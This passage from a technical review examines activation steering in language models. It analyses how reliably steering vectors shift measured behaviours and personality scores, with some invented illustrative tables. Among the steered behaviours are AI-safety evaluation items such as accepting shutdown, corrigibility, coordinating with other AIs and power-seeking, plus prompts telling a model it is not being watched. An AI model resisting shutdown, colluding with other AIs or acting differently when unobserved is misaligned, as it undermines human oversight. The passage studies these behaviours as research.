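| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to its goals) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward (less now over more later) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
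| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

(Despite its name, the survival-instinct scale appears to run toward accepting shutdown. The system prompt meant to raise the score tells the model that it is happy to be turned off.)

Subtracting the vector lowered the probability in all 14 cases, and adding it raised the probability in 11. The exceptions are myopic reward in the 7B model and sycophancy in both models. Sycophancy is highest without steering, so either adding or subtracting the vector reduces it. A ceiling can't explain this, because a probability of 0.69 could still rise substantially. A researcher who compared only −1 with +1 would still find an increase in both models and conclude that the vector works.

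Three coefficients are too few to establish the shape of a curve. In log-odds, the 7B average for corrigibility rises by 1.96 when the coefficient goes from −1 to 0 and by 1.74 when it goes from 0 to +1, which is close to a straight line. The corresponding increases are 0.89 and 1.95 for coordination with other AIs, and 1.90 and 0.75 for hallucination. With only 50 questions per behaviour, some of these differences may be noise.

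### Steering combined with prompts and fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues also wrote system prompts, instructions placed before the conversation, that told the 13B model to show each behaviour or its opposite. The vector alone raised the average score for the target answer more than the prompt alone did for four of the seven behaviours, and less for the other three. Using both raised the score more than either alone for five behaviours. For corrigibility, the average was 57% with neither, 79% with the prompt, 83% with the vector and 93% with both. For the other two behaviours, sycophancy and refusal, adding the vector to the prompt lowered the score slightly.

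An opposing prompt reduced the vector's effect for some behaviours but not for others. For coordination with other AIs, survival instinct and refusal, the vector added about as much to the log-odds with such a prompt as without one, or slightly more. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' finding that steering adds the same amount however many examples the prompt contains. For myopic reward, the vector added about half as much, and for corrigibility its effect fell from 1.3 to 0.24 when the prompt told the model to resist changes. Averaging probabilities over items may account for part of these drops.

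For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on the same questions, either toward the behaviour or away from it. This usually pushed the probabilities of the two-option answers close to 0 or 1, where steering could barely change them. After training against myopic reward, adding the steering vector raised the probability of the short-sighted answer only from 0.00 to 0.01. But in written answers, which GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 for the same behaviour, it raised the score from 0.92 to 6.00, so the vector still had a strong effect on the fine-tuned model that the two-option probabilities were too extreme to show.

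The two kinds of test also give different results in the original model. Going from −1 to +1 raised refusal on the choice items from 42% to 89%, while the rating of written refusals stayed at 4.6. For sycophancy, the ratings of written answers rose steadily from 0.26 to 0.58 to 1.26, while the choice items peaked at zero. A curve from two-option items therefore may not predict what the model writes.

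### A slope for every item

In 2024, Tan and colleagues extended the test to 40 datasets, most of them from a large collection of questions written by a language model. The datasets covered personality traits, political and religious views, ethical positions and attitudes to AI risk. For each dataset, they used 40% of the items to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to test the vector. Their main models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, steered at layer 13, and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, steered at layer 21.

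They measured the logit difference $m$ at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. Since these coefficients are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope simplifies to

$$b = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k m_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2} = \frac{1.5\,(m_{1.5}-m_{-1.5}) + (m_{1}-m_{-1}) + 0.5\,(m_{0.5}-m_{-0.5})}{7}$$

The unsteered answer does not affect the slope, and when the curve is a straight line, the two outermost coefficients account for 64% of the slope. The slope thus measures the difference between steering up and steering down, so a curve that peaks at zero, like the one for sycophancy in Llama 2, can still have a positive slope.

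Tan and colleagues' main finding was that, when they fitted a slope to each item separately, the slopes in every dataset varied widely and some were negative. For corrigibility toward a neutral new goal, one of the most steerable behaviours, the slopes formed a single broad group around a high median. Less steerable datasets, such as the one for myopic reward, often had two separate groups of items, and in some of these datasets one whole group had negative slopes. Several datasets had nearly as many items with negative slopes as with positive ones.

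A poor choice of layer does not explain the failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the datasets with the lowest slopes, they found the same best layer for almost all of them. Using other ranges of coefficients also hardly changed the overall pattern.

Steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour and its questions than on the model. Llama and Qwen ranked the datasets similarly by average slope, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and Tan and colleagues also found high correlations with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. The spread of slopes within a dataset was less consistent between Llama and Qwen, with a correlation of 0.47, so a behaviour that can be steered reliably in one model may be less reliable in another.

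### How a vector can learn the answer letter

Contrastive activation addition compares two prompts that end in different letters, so every activation difference contains the effect of the letter as well as the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour contributes $t$ to each difference, and ending in "A" instead of "B" contributes $\ell$. An item whose target answer is "A" then gives $t + \ell$, and an item whose target answer is "B" gives $t - \ell$. If a share $q$ of the items has "A" as the target, the steering vector is

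$$v = t + (2q-1)\,\ell$$

The steering vector contains the whole letter effect $\ell$ if "A" is always the target, but the effect cancels if "A" is the target for exactly half the items. Choosing the target's letter by coin flip for each of 400 items would typically leave about 5% of $\ell$, which matters only if the letter effect is much larger than the effect of the behaviour.

Any remaining letter effect pushes the model toward the same letter on every test item. Suppose that, per unit of steering, the behaviour part of a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the target answer and the letter part adds 2 to the log-odds of "A". The slope is then 3 on items where "A" is the target and −1 on items where "B" is the target. On a balanced test the average slope is 1, which is correct for the behaviour, but half of the items are anti-steerable. If "A" were the target on every item, the average slope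 would be 3 and no item would move the wrong way.

Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters, and "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers, but the slopes still depended on which letter or word marked the target answer. The vector for corrigibility toward a neutral goal worked better when the target was "B", while a vector for awareness of being a language model worked better when it was "A". Neither letter was easier to steer toward overall, but most of the Yes/No datasets were easier to steer toward "Yes". The letter and word together explained a large part of the variation between items in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

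Balancing removes the letter effect from the vector only if the effect is equally large whether the target answer is "A" or "B". If it is larger when the target is "A", part of it remains after averaging. Even a vector with no letter effect could favour one letter, because later layers may turn a push toward the behaviour into a stronger push toward "A" than toward "B". Tan and colleagues do not establish which of these happens.

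They distinguish this steerability bias from the ordinary preference of many models for one answer position. A model that prefers "A" before steering starts higher on items where "A" is the target, and researchers can correct for that by subtracting a constant from the log-odds. This correction cannot remove a steerability bias because it leaves the slope unchanged.

Researchers can estimate the bias by splitting the items into four groups. The slopes below are invented.

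| Target answer | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| No | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average over the four groups is 1.25, which estimates the effect on the behaviour. Items with "Yes" as the target average 2.5 and those with "No" average 0, so the vector also adds 1.25 to "Yes" regardless of the statement. Comparing the columns in the same way shows that it adds 0.5 to "A". A balanced test gives the right average here, but a quarter of the items still move the wrong way.

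The estimate for letters is more trustworthy than the one for "Yes" and "No", because a researcher can swap an item's options and change only the letter. Changing the target from "Yes" to "No" requires a different statement, one that someone with the trait would reject. A lower slope on such statements could mean that the vector favours "Yes", or that it has less influence on how the model handles denials of the trait.

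### What predicts a steerable behaviour

If the letters and words explain only part of the variation, the rest may come from how the model represents each behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025; not the Braun who studied yes/no questions about legal texts) looked for signs of this in the activations used to build the vectors. He steered Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 36 of the same datasets, using 250 items to build each vector and 500 to test it. Like Tan and colleagues, he fitted the slope over coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, but he counted an item as anti-steerable if a coefficient of 1 lowered its logit difference.

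The two definitions can give different results for the same item. In the 7B model's average for sycophancy, the probability of the target answer is 0.54 at −1, 0.69 at 0 and 0.62 at +1. The slope is positive, so an item with this curve would be steerable by Tan and colleagues' definition. It would be anti-steerable by Braun's, because adding the vector makes the target answer less likely than it is without steering. Braun's definition is more useful to someone who wants more of a behaviour.

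By this count, about a third of all items moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun also compared vectors built with seven kinds of prompt. On the six most steerable datasets, the average gain in log-odds was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the kind of prompt, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of items moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the items moved the wrong way, and some kinds of prompt produced an average change in the wrong direction.

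Braun's first predictor is how closely the activation differences from single items align. He measured the cosine between each difference and the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Datasets with higher average cosines had steeper slopes, larger effects and fewer anti-steerable items, and all three relationships were statistically significant.

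The lengths of the vectors give an idea of the size of the contrast. When differences point in different directions they partly cancel, which makes their average shorter. In the most steerable datasets a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If the differences $\Delta_i$ within a dataset all had the same length, their average cosine with the vector $v$ would be

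$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta_i^{\top}v}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\|v\|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is that common length. Braun found that the lengths vary little within a dataset, so the average cosine should be around 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. Even the best vectors are therefore only a rough match for the differences that went into them.

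The second predictor is how well the steering vector separates the two kinds of activation. Braun projected each activation onto the line through the two group averages and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{+}^2+\sigma_{-}^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the average positions for target and non-target answers, and $\sigma_{+}^2$ and $\sigma_{-}^2$ their variances. At a $d'$ of 1, the averages are one standard deviation apart and the groups overlap heavily. At 4 they hardly overlap. For the most steerable behaviours the two groups were completely separate, and for the least steerable they overlapped. A higher $d'$ was also significantly related to steeper slopes, larger effects and fewer anti-steerable items.

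Braun also trained linear classifiers to find the directions that best separate the groups, and these separated even the least steerable datasets completely. This is weak evidence that the model represents every behaviour clearly or that the average difference is a poor guide to the right direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same activations used for training. Each classifier had 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each, and a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups when there are more dimensions than data points.

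Both predictors are only correlated with good steering, as Braun acknowledges, and his comparison of prompts is a reason not to treat agreement as its cause. Some prompts had no answer letter at the end and either told the model to show or avoid the behaviour or gave it five worked examples. The differences from these prompts agreed so much better that ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. This is probably because every pair contained the same instruction or examples. Yet these vectors steered no better than the standard ones. Braun tested them all on the standard format, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

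*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same experiments, reports that between 29% and 43% of items moved the wrong way, depending on which of the seven kinds of prompt was used. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between them, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun's thesis found less agreement on single items, where the effects of different vectors were only loosely related and sometimes negatively correlated. Whether an item is anti-steerable therefore depends on the vector as well as the item, so the benefit of dropping anti-steerable items from a test would not carry over to another vector.

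### Higher strengths and unfamiliar questions

The slopes so far come from coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested coefficients up to ±10 on Llama 3 8B and 70B Instruct, and stopped there because the models wrote gibberish beyond that range. They steered the Big Five personality traits, political leaning, and safety-related behaviours such as honesty, corrigibility and seeking power. They let the model write its answer and counted how often it picked the target option.

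On new questions from the datasets used to build the vectors, the share of target answers rose as the coefficient increased from 0 to 2 in the 8B model and from 0 to 6 in the 70B model, then fell with stronger steering. Some of this decline must come from gibberish answers, which pick neither option and so cannot count as target answers. Log-odds computed from the two answer letters would not show this part of the decline.

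The 70B curve looked like a horizontally stretched copy of the 8B curve, with a peak of the same height. Hao and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness in the larger model. However, they multiplied the raw vectors by the coefficient, so, as with Wu and Henriksson's models, the steering may have been weaker relative to the larger model's activations.

Hao and colleagues tested the vectors on 540 unfamiliar questions, which they generated to resemble user requests. Half asked the model to choose between two courses of action, and half were open-ended. One question was whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team. The 70B model rated the answers for the target behaviour and coherence. The behaviour ratings rose at most slightly as steering strength increased from −2 to 2. Hao and colleagues conclude that the vectors made no obvious difference.

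Tan and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion, but they tested a smaller change. They kept the same type of question and put an instruction before it, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." The average slopes with and without such instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although the slopes were usually lower with the instructions. The more an instruction changed the unsteered answers, the more of their effect the vectors tended to lose. Together, the two studies suggest that a vector from two-option items keeps its effect better when the context changes than when the type of question changes.

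Panickssery and colleagues found that steering affected written answers, but for most behaviours they made the questions by removing the options from their held-out choice items. The questions therefore still matched the topics and phrasing of the data used to build the vectors.

Building the vectors from more data is unlikely to help much. Hao and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 100 examples, and Braun found that 150 were enough for a stable direction in most datasets.

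### What a smooth average hides

Hao and colleagues plot curves averaged over all their behaviours, but the size of the peak varied between behaviours, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in both models. Averaging over items within one behaviour also hides variation. When every item is tested at the same coefficients, the slope of the average log-odds equals the average of the item slopes, however much those slopes differ.

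In an invented example, two vectors act on a set of items that all start at log-odds of −1. The first vector has a slope of 1 on every item. The second has a slope of 3 on 60% of the items and −2 on the other 40%, so its average slope is also 1.

| At a coefficient of 1.5 | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average probability of the target answer | 62% | 59% |
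| Items where the target answer is more likely | 100% | 60% |
| Items that moved the wrong way | 0% | 40% |

The average log-odds follow the same straight line for both vectors, and the average probabilities are almost equal at this strength. But under greedy decoding, the first vector changes every answer to the target, while the second fails to change two answers in five and makes those answers harder to change.

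The share of anti-steerable items gives a rough estimate of how much the effects vary within a dataset. If the effects were normally distributed, a share of one third would imply a standard deviation 2.3 times the average effect. For the six most steerable datasets in Braun's experiments, the standard deviation would still be about 0.8 to 1.3 times the average. A dataset with an average effect of 2.5 in log-odds could then include many items that gain 5 and some that lose 1.

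The share of anti-steerable items alone can mislead, though, because an item counts as anti-steerable however small its negative effect is. About half of the items would move the wrong way if a vector only added a little noise, but also if it strongly pushed half of them toward the target and half away from it. Comparing the sizes of the item slopes with those from matched random vectors would distinguish the two cases. Tan and colleagues found separate groups of slopes for behaviours such as myopic reward. These groups look more like opposing effects, since noise would produce a single group around zero.

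## Big Five questionnaires and situational tests across a range of strengths

Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The 120-item inventory that Blas and colleagues used asks the model to rate how well short statements describe it. When researchers steer a model toward one of these traits, its scores on written situational tests mostly rise steadily up to the strongest useful coefficient. Its inventory scores change less regularly, even with the same models and steering vectors.

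### A forced choice about extraversion

Frising and Balcells steered Llama 3.3 70B with probe vectors fitted to the trait scores of 406 fictional characters. They recorded activations on ten questions per character. Some questions, such as one about a difficult decision, allow answers that reflect personality, while others, such as "What are the primary colors?", do not. Before fitting, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same trait score, which evened out other differences between the characters. They fitted separate vectors to the activations at the last prompt token, the average over the whole prompt and the average over the response.

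Steering added a vector at the last token of the prompt in every layer. Answers stayed coherent at coefficients from −0.4 to 0.4 and degraded into gibberish beyond that range.

Their main test listed ten self-descriptions, five extraverted ("I am the life of the party") and five introverted ("I have little to say"), and asked the model to pick the five that fit it best. Half came from the questionnaire used to build the vectors and half from another inventory. With the vector from the prompt average, the model's choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted as the coefficient rose, without reversing. The vector from the response average gave more gradual changes but was less reliable. The last-token vector did not steer reliably, although it cleanly separated adjectives for high and low trait levels when used as a probe. Gilg and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma between how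 well vectors work as probes and how well they steer.

This test shows that the vector can change the model's choices, but it gives little information about how they change with steering strength. The model picks five statements, of which zero to five can be extraverted, so the score has only six possible values. The test also uses a single list of statements about one trait.

When Frising and Balcells put the description of an extraverted character in the prompt, the model gave extraverted answers at every steering coefficient. They conclude that explicit descriptions override the vector, but the answers would look the same if the effects of the description and the vector simply added in log-odds. For example, if the description adds 6 to the log-odds of an extraverted answer that starts at 50%, and the vector at −0.4 subtracts 3, the probability of that answer falls from 99.8% to 95% and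 the model's choice does not change. Positive steering has even less room to change the answers, because they are already extraverted. Measuring the log-odds would show whether the vector had stopped working or was just too weak to reverse the choice.

The vectors also had little effect on written answers to open questions, such as how the model would deal with an unsatisfied customer. Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the answers, not by scoring them numerically, and they note that personality may show only subtly in such scenarios.

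### Fourteen models, steered until they lose fluency

Blas and colleagues covered far more models and measured written answers numerically. They used 14 instruction-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters: three from the Llama 3 family, four from Gemma 3, two from Olmo 3 and five from Qwen3. For each trait, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote first-person statements, and the researchers kept 500 that express the trait and 500 that express its opposite. They used the activations on these statements to build six vectors at every layer, four from probes and two from mean differences.

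They then raised the coefficient one centroid unit at a time, both toward and away from each trait. At every step, the model took the inventory and a situational test. It could answer the inventory only with a letter from A to E. On the situational test, it completed a sentence that began "I would", in at most 64 tokens. GPT-5.1 had written the scenarios from the inventory items and a collection of everyday events, so the two tests cover similar content. The model always gave its most probable answer.

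The sweeps had no fixed upper limit. They ended when the situational answers lost fluency, which a classifier trained on judgements of grammatical acceptability scored from 0 to 1. A sweep stopped under any of three conditions:

- the average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered level;
- more than 5% of the answers fell below 90% of that level;
- the answers to both tests repeated word for word for three steps in a row.

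These rules catch broken sentences and loops but not grammatical answers that ignore the scenario, so they may allow steering strengths at which the model's answers are incoherent.

Blas and colleagues discarded the steps in each sweep that produced non-fluent answers or did not move the score in the intended direction. They then picked the layer and coefficient with the strongest effect. The smallest Gemma model, gemma-3-1b-it, produced only one valid result, and they left the model out of the later analyses.

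To see how the score changes from its unsteered level to its best level, they tested ten equally spaced coefficients, from zero to the best one, at the best layer. For openness in gemma-3-12b-it, for example, the coefficients ranged from 0 to 8 centroid units at layer 26. With 13 models, five traits and two directions, this gave 130 curves for the steered traits. They used the mean-difference vectors built from full statements, which had worked best.

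Blas and colleagues fitted a straight line to each curve and computed $R^2$, the share of the variance in the scores that the line explains. $R^2$ was at least 0.95 for 47.69% of the curves, at least 0.85 for 89.23% and at least 0.75 for 96.15%. Only 32 of the 1,300 tested steps failed the fluency rules. They conclude that their vectors are "reliable, near-linear control knobs".

### How straight the curves are

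These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. The table gives the $R^2$ of a straight line fitted to ten equally spaced points on curves of known shape.

| Shape of the curve | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 |
| Logistic S-curve from 2% to 98% | 0.96 |
| Slope that shrinks steadily to zero at the last coefficient | 0.93 |
| Even rise for six steps, then flat for three | 0.91 |
| Single jump halfway, flat before and after | 0.76 |

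A nearly complete S-curve would pass the strictest threshold, and a score that stays flat over the last third of the range would pass the middle one. A single jump would count as "roughly linear" if it came halfway. The thresholds exclude a score that changes almost entirely at the start or end of the range; for instance, a jump between the second and third of the ten coefficients gives an $R^2$ of only 0.48. The results show that the effect is usually spread over much of the range, but not that equal steps have equal effects. Among the curves for traits that the vector did not target, 41% also had an $R^2$ of at least 0.85.

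The choice of range also favours a straight line, because every curve stops at its best score, before any decline. The fits cover only the best layer, and a weaker layer may have a different curve. The rule that discarded steps in the wrong direction matters less, because Blas and colleagues used it to choose the layer and the endpoint, not the ten fitted points. But because of that rule, the fits describe vectors only at settings where they worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often steering fails.

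The scoring is another reason for caution. Blas and colleagues do not name the scorer for the fitted curves, but it was almost certainly their classifier, which they say they use only in sweeps over coefficients. The classifier rates answers without the scenario, by how closely they resemble the statements used to build the vectors, so a rising score need not mean more conscientious or extraverted behaviour.

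GPT-5.1 did rate the answers at the endpoints. Blas and colleagues summarise steering in each model by

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t}\left(\mu_{t,\uparrow} + 6 - \mu_{t,\downarrow}\right)$$

where $\mu_{t,\uparrow}$ and $\mu_{t,\downarrow}$ are the average scores for trait $t$ after steering toward and away from it. The maximum is 10. A vector with no effect gets 6, because the two scores are then equal and cancel. The best scores from the sweeps give values between 8.2 and 9.7, while GPT-5.1's ratings give values between 7.5 and 9.3. GPT-5.1 gave a lower value for every one of the 13 models, by 0.3 to 0.7. Most of the effect therefore survives a scorer that sees the scenario, but only at the endpoints. The straightness of the path between them still depends on the classifier.

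Because the scale effectively starts at 6, percentage gains in $\Phi$ understate differences between methods. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the vector scored 8.5 and a personality prompt 7.3. Blas and colleagues report a difference of this size as a gain of 16.44%, but the vector's effect was nearly twice as large as the prompt's when measured from 6.

### What the inventory shows

The inventory has no corresponding fitted curves. Blas and colleagues used it at every step of their sweeps, but found no clear pattern by layer and continued only with the situational tests. In written answers, by contrast, steering usually worked best in the middle layers.

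The best type of vector was also less clear on the inventory than on the situational tests. Blas and colleagues counted how often each type had the strongest effect, crediting every type in a tie. On the situational tests, mean differences from full statements had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons, and no other type did in more than 2.1%. On the inventory, that type had the strongest effect in 47.3% of comparisons, and the other five types did in 19.1% to 28.6%.

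In Qwen3-1.7B, steering affects conscientiousness scores on the two tests quite differently. Without steering, the model scores just under 4 on the inventory and about 3.7 on the situational test. The table gives the most extreme scores reached with each type of vector.

| Vector | Inventory, toward | Inventory, away | Situational, toward | Situational, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four probe vectors | 4.2 to 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 to 4.1 | 2.2 to 3.4 |
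| Mean difference, Yes/No | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mean difference, full statements | 4.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

On the situational test, the full-statement vector is clearly the strongest in both directions. On the inventory, all six vectors reach the same minimum of 2.8, although their effects on written answers range from weak to very strong. This may be because the model gives the same letter to every item. On a scale with about as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items, such a model scores close to 3 whichever letter it picks. Meyer and colleagues found five models that answered this way without any steering. Checking for invalid answers would miss this pattern, but separate averages for forward- and reverse-keyed items would reveal it.

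The steps may also be too large to show part of the inventory's response. For three of the six vectors, the highest inventory score in this model came at the first layer and a coefficient of 1, the smallest step in the sweep, so any gradual rise between 0 and 1 would not show. Steps of a whole centroid unit may be too coarse for some inventory settings even if they suit written answers, which in this model responded best to the full-statement vector at a coefficient of 9.

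The form of the answer could explain much of the contrast between the two tests. An inventory answer is a single letter, so the vector must change the model's choice in one step. A situational answer can run to 64 tokens, and each word that fits the trait becomes part of the context for the next. The full-statement vectors also come from first-person sentences, which are much more like an answer beginning "I would" than like a single letter. Finally, the situational scorer was trained on those same sentences, so its scores may depend partly on an answer's wording, which does not affect the inventory score.

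### Ten trait vectors in Qwen2.5

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, give more detail on single traits because they report scores at fixed coefficients, not just the best result. They used the persona-vector recipe to build ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each of the five traits, and added them at layer 20. They then asked the model questions they had not used to build the vectors, and GPT-4.1-mini rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer expressed the target trait.

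| Target | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive (high openness) | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent (low openness) | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable (high conscientiousness) | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing (high extraversion) | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary (low extraversion) | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
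| Compassionate (high agreeableness) | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm (low neuroticism) | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The scores for "solitary" come closest to a straight line, with gains of 21, 16 and 16 points per step. For "dependable" and "calm", the unsteered model already scores above 93, and positive steering adds almost nothing. Negative steering lowers these scores by 25 and 41 points, so the vectors do have an effect when the scores aren't already near the maximum. The score for "careless" hardly changes from −1 to 0, then rises by 81 points in a single step. A straight line still explains 86% of the variance in those four scores, which again shows that an $R^2$ of 0.85 is little evidence of a linear relationship.

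"Self-interested" reaches only 20.8 at a coefficient of 2. Feng and colleagues believe this is because safety training makes the model resist the trait. But the gains grow with each step, from 2.9 to 4.9 to 8.2 points, as they would at the bottom of an S-curve. "Nervous" also rose slowly at first, gaining only 6.4 points up to a coefficient of zero, and then rose by 33 and 51 points. Testing higher coefficients would show whether self-interest also rises steeply or levels off at a low score.

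Unlike Blas and colleagues, Feng and colleagues checked their scorer, GPT-4.1-mini, across the whole range of coefficients. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same answers. Their averages were within 2.2 points of GPT-4.1-mini's, and their curves had the same flat and steep sections. Three human experts also rated 200 answers from a second test without knowing the coefficients, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini's. There were only 20 answers per vector, spread over four coefficients, so much of that correlation could come from large differences between answers at different coefficients. This makes it weaker evidence that the scorer measures small changes within the curve accurately.

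That second test is a situational test, though it is based on the BFI-44 questionnaire. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questionnaire's statements as scenarios. The steered model answered in its own words, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5. Feng and colleagues report a linear relationship over coefficients from −1 to 2 for every vector except "dependable", with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. But a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.81, so an S-curve could also produce correlations this high.

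The choice of layer strongly affected the scores. At a coefficient of 1, the "careless" vector gave a score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. The neighbouring layers may still be suitable for steering, because each layer has its own vector and a raw coefficient of 1 may not push equally hard in each. The curve is so steep that a somewhat weaker push could leave the score near the bottom. Sweeping the coefficient at every layer, as Blas and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

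### High scores from few valid answers

A situational test can also offer fixed options, which makes scoring simpler but adds the risk that the model chooses none of them. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) measured this risk in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each item describes a user's situation and offers several pieces of advice that reflect a high or low level of a trait. The model reasons in writing and then chooses. An answer is valid if it is coherent and contains a choice. The valid rate is the share of all answers that are valid, and the trait score is the share of valid answers that choose a high-trait option.

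They tested contrastive activation addition at coefficients of −2 and +2, the size they took from earlier work.

| Trait | Score at −2 | Score at 0 | Score at +2 | Valid at −2 | Valid at 0 | Valid at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 80% | 96% | 93% |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 86% | 98% | 92% |
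| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 28% | 96% | 14% |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 97% | 96% | 94% |

The neuroticism score rises from 0.21 to 0.93, the largest change in the table, but only 14% of the answers at +2 are valid. As a share of all items, high-neuroticism choices fall from about 20% to 13%, and the score rises because the other valid choices fall even more. For conscientiousness and extraversion, steering in either direction lowers the score, as it did for sycophancy in Llama 2 Chat.

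Zhang and colleagues obtained more orderly results with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. For each trait they chose one direction and scaled it by its largest recorded activation. As the coefficient went from −1 to 0 to +1, the scores rose at each step for all five traits, and at least 94% of the answers were valid. Openness rose only slightly, from 0.516 to 0.544. Neuroticism rose from 0.10 to 0.21 to 0.44. Its two steps are similar in log-odds, at 0.86 and 1.08, so the second is about twice as large in raw score mostly because the starting score was low.

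The comparison favors the sparse directions, because Zhang and colleagues selected them by testing several strengths but added the contrastive vectors at the same layers without a similar search. A coefficient of 2 may have been far too strong for the neuroticism vector in this model. They tested only one positive and one negative coefficient, so it is unclear whether a smaller positive one would have raised the score while keeping the answers valid.

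### Where the studies agree and differ

The studies of written answers all find that the effect of steering depends heavily on the model's unsteered score. A model that already writes dependable or calm answers has little room to score higher and plenty to score lower, though how much depends on the scorer. Feng and colleagues found no useful gain in dependability for Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 93.5 out of 100. Blas and colleagues raised conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B from about 3.7 to 5.0 out of 5. The models may differ, but the tests differ too. A judge that reads a full, helpful answer can easily rate it as dependable, while a classifier that checks how closely an answer resembles conscientious self-descriptions leaves more room for a higher score.

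Models may resist steering toward low agreeableness at one strength but give way at a higher one, which could explain why the studies disagree. Feng and colleagues stopped at a raw coefficient of 2 and found strong resistance to steering toward self-interest. Blas and colleagues increased the strength until the models lost fluency, and lowered agreeableness scores to between 1.0 and 2.0 out of 5 in all 13 models. The comparison is inexact because the studies used different vectors, and a disagreeable statement isn't necessarily selfish.

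Token position is a likely cause of the weak effect on written answers in Llama 3.3 70B. Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, so it could influence later words only through what the model carried forward from there. Blas and colleagues added it throughout the response and found that steering fewer tokens weakened the effect. The type of vector could also matter. Frising and Balcells used probe weights, and in the comparison by Blas and colleagues, probe vectors almost never had the strongest effect on written answers. However, those probes classified "Yes" and "No" activations, while Frising and Balcells's were regressions on the trait scores of fictional characters.

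The studies also seem to disagree on whether steering works alongside a persona prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the vector had no visible effect when the prompt contained a character description. Blas and colleagues combined their vectors with prompts for the same trait and direction, and GPT-5.1 rated the combination above either method alone in 13 of the 14 models. The two results are compatible if the effects of prompts and vectors add together. In that case, a vector that supports the prompt can strengthen a written answer, but one that opposes it must cancel the prompt's effect before a forced choice changes.

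## Value vectors and scores on value questionnaires

Questionnaires also measure values, the broad goals that people treat as important, such as security or power. In the model with the most complete results, steering toward a value raises its score by one to three points on a six-point scale. The theory behind these questionnaires predicts which other values should rise or fall, so researchers can test whether a vector changes the intended value or something that many values have in common. The evidence on that is much less clear.

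### The value circle

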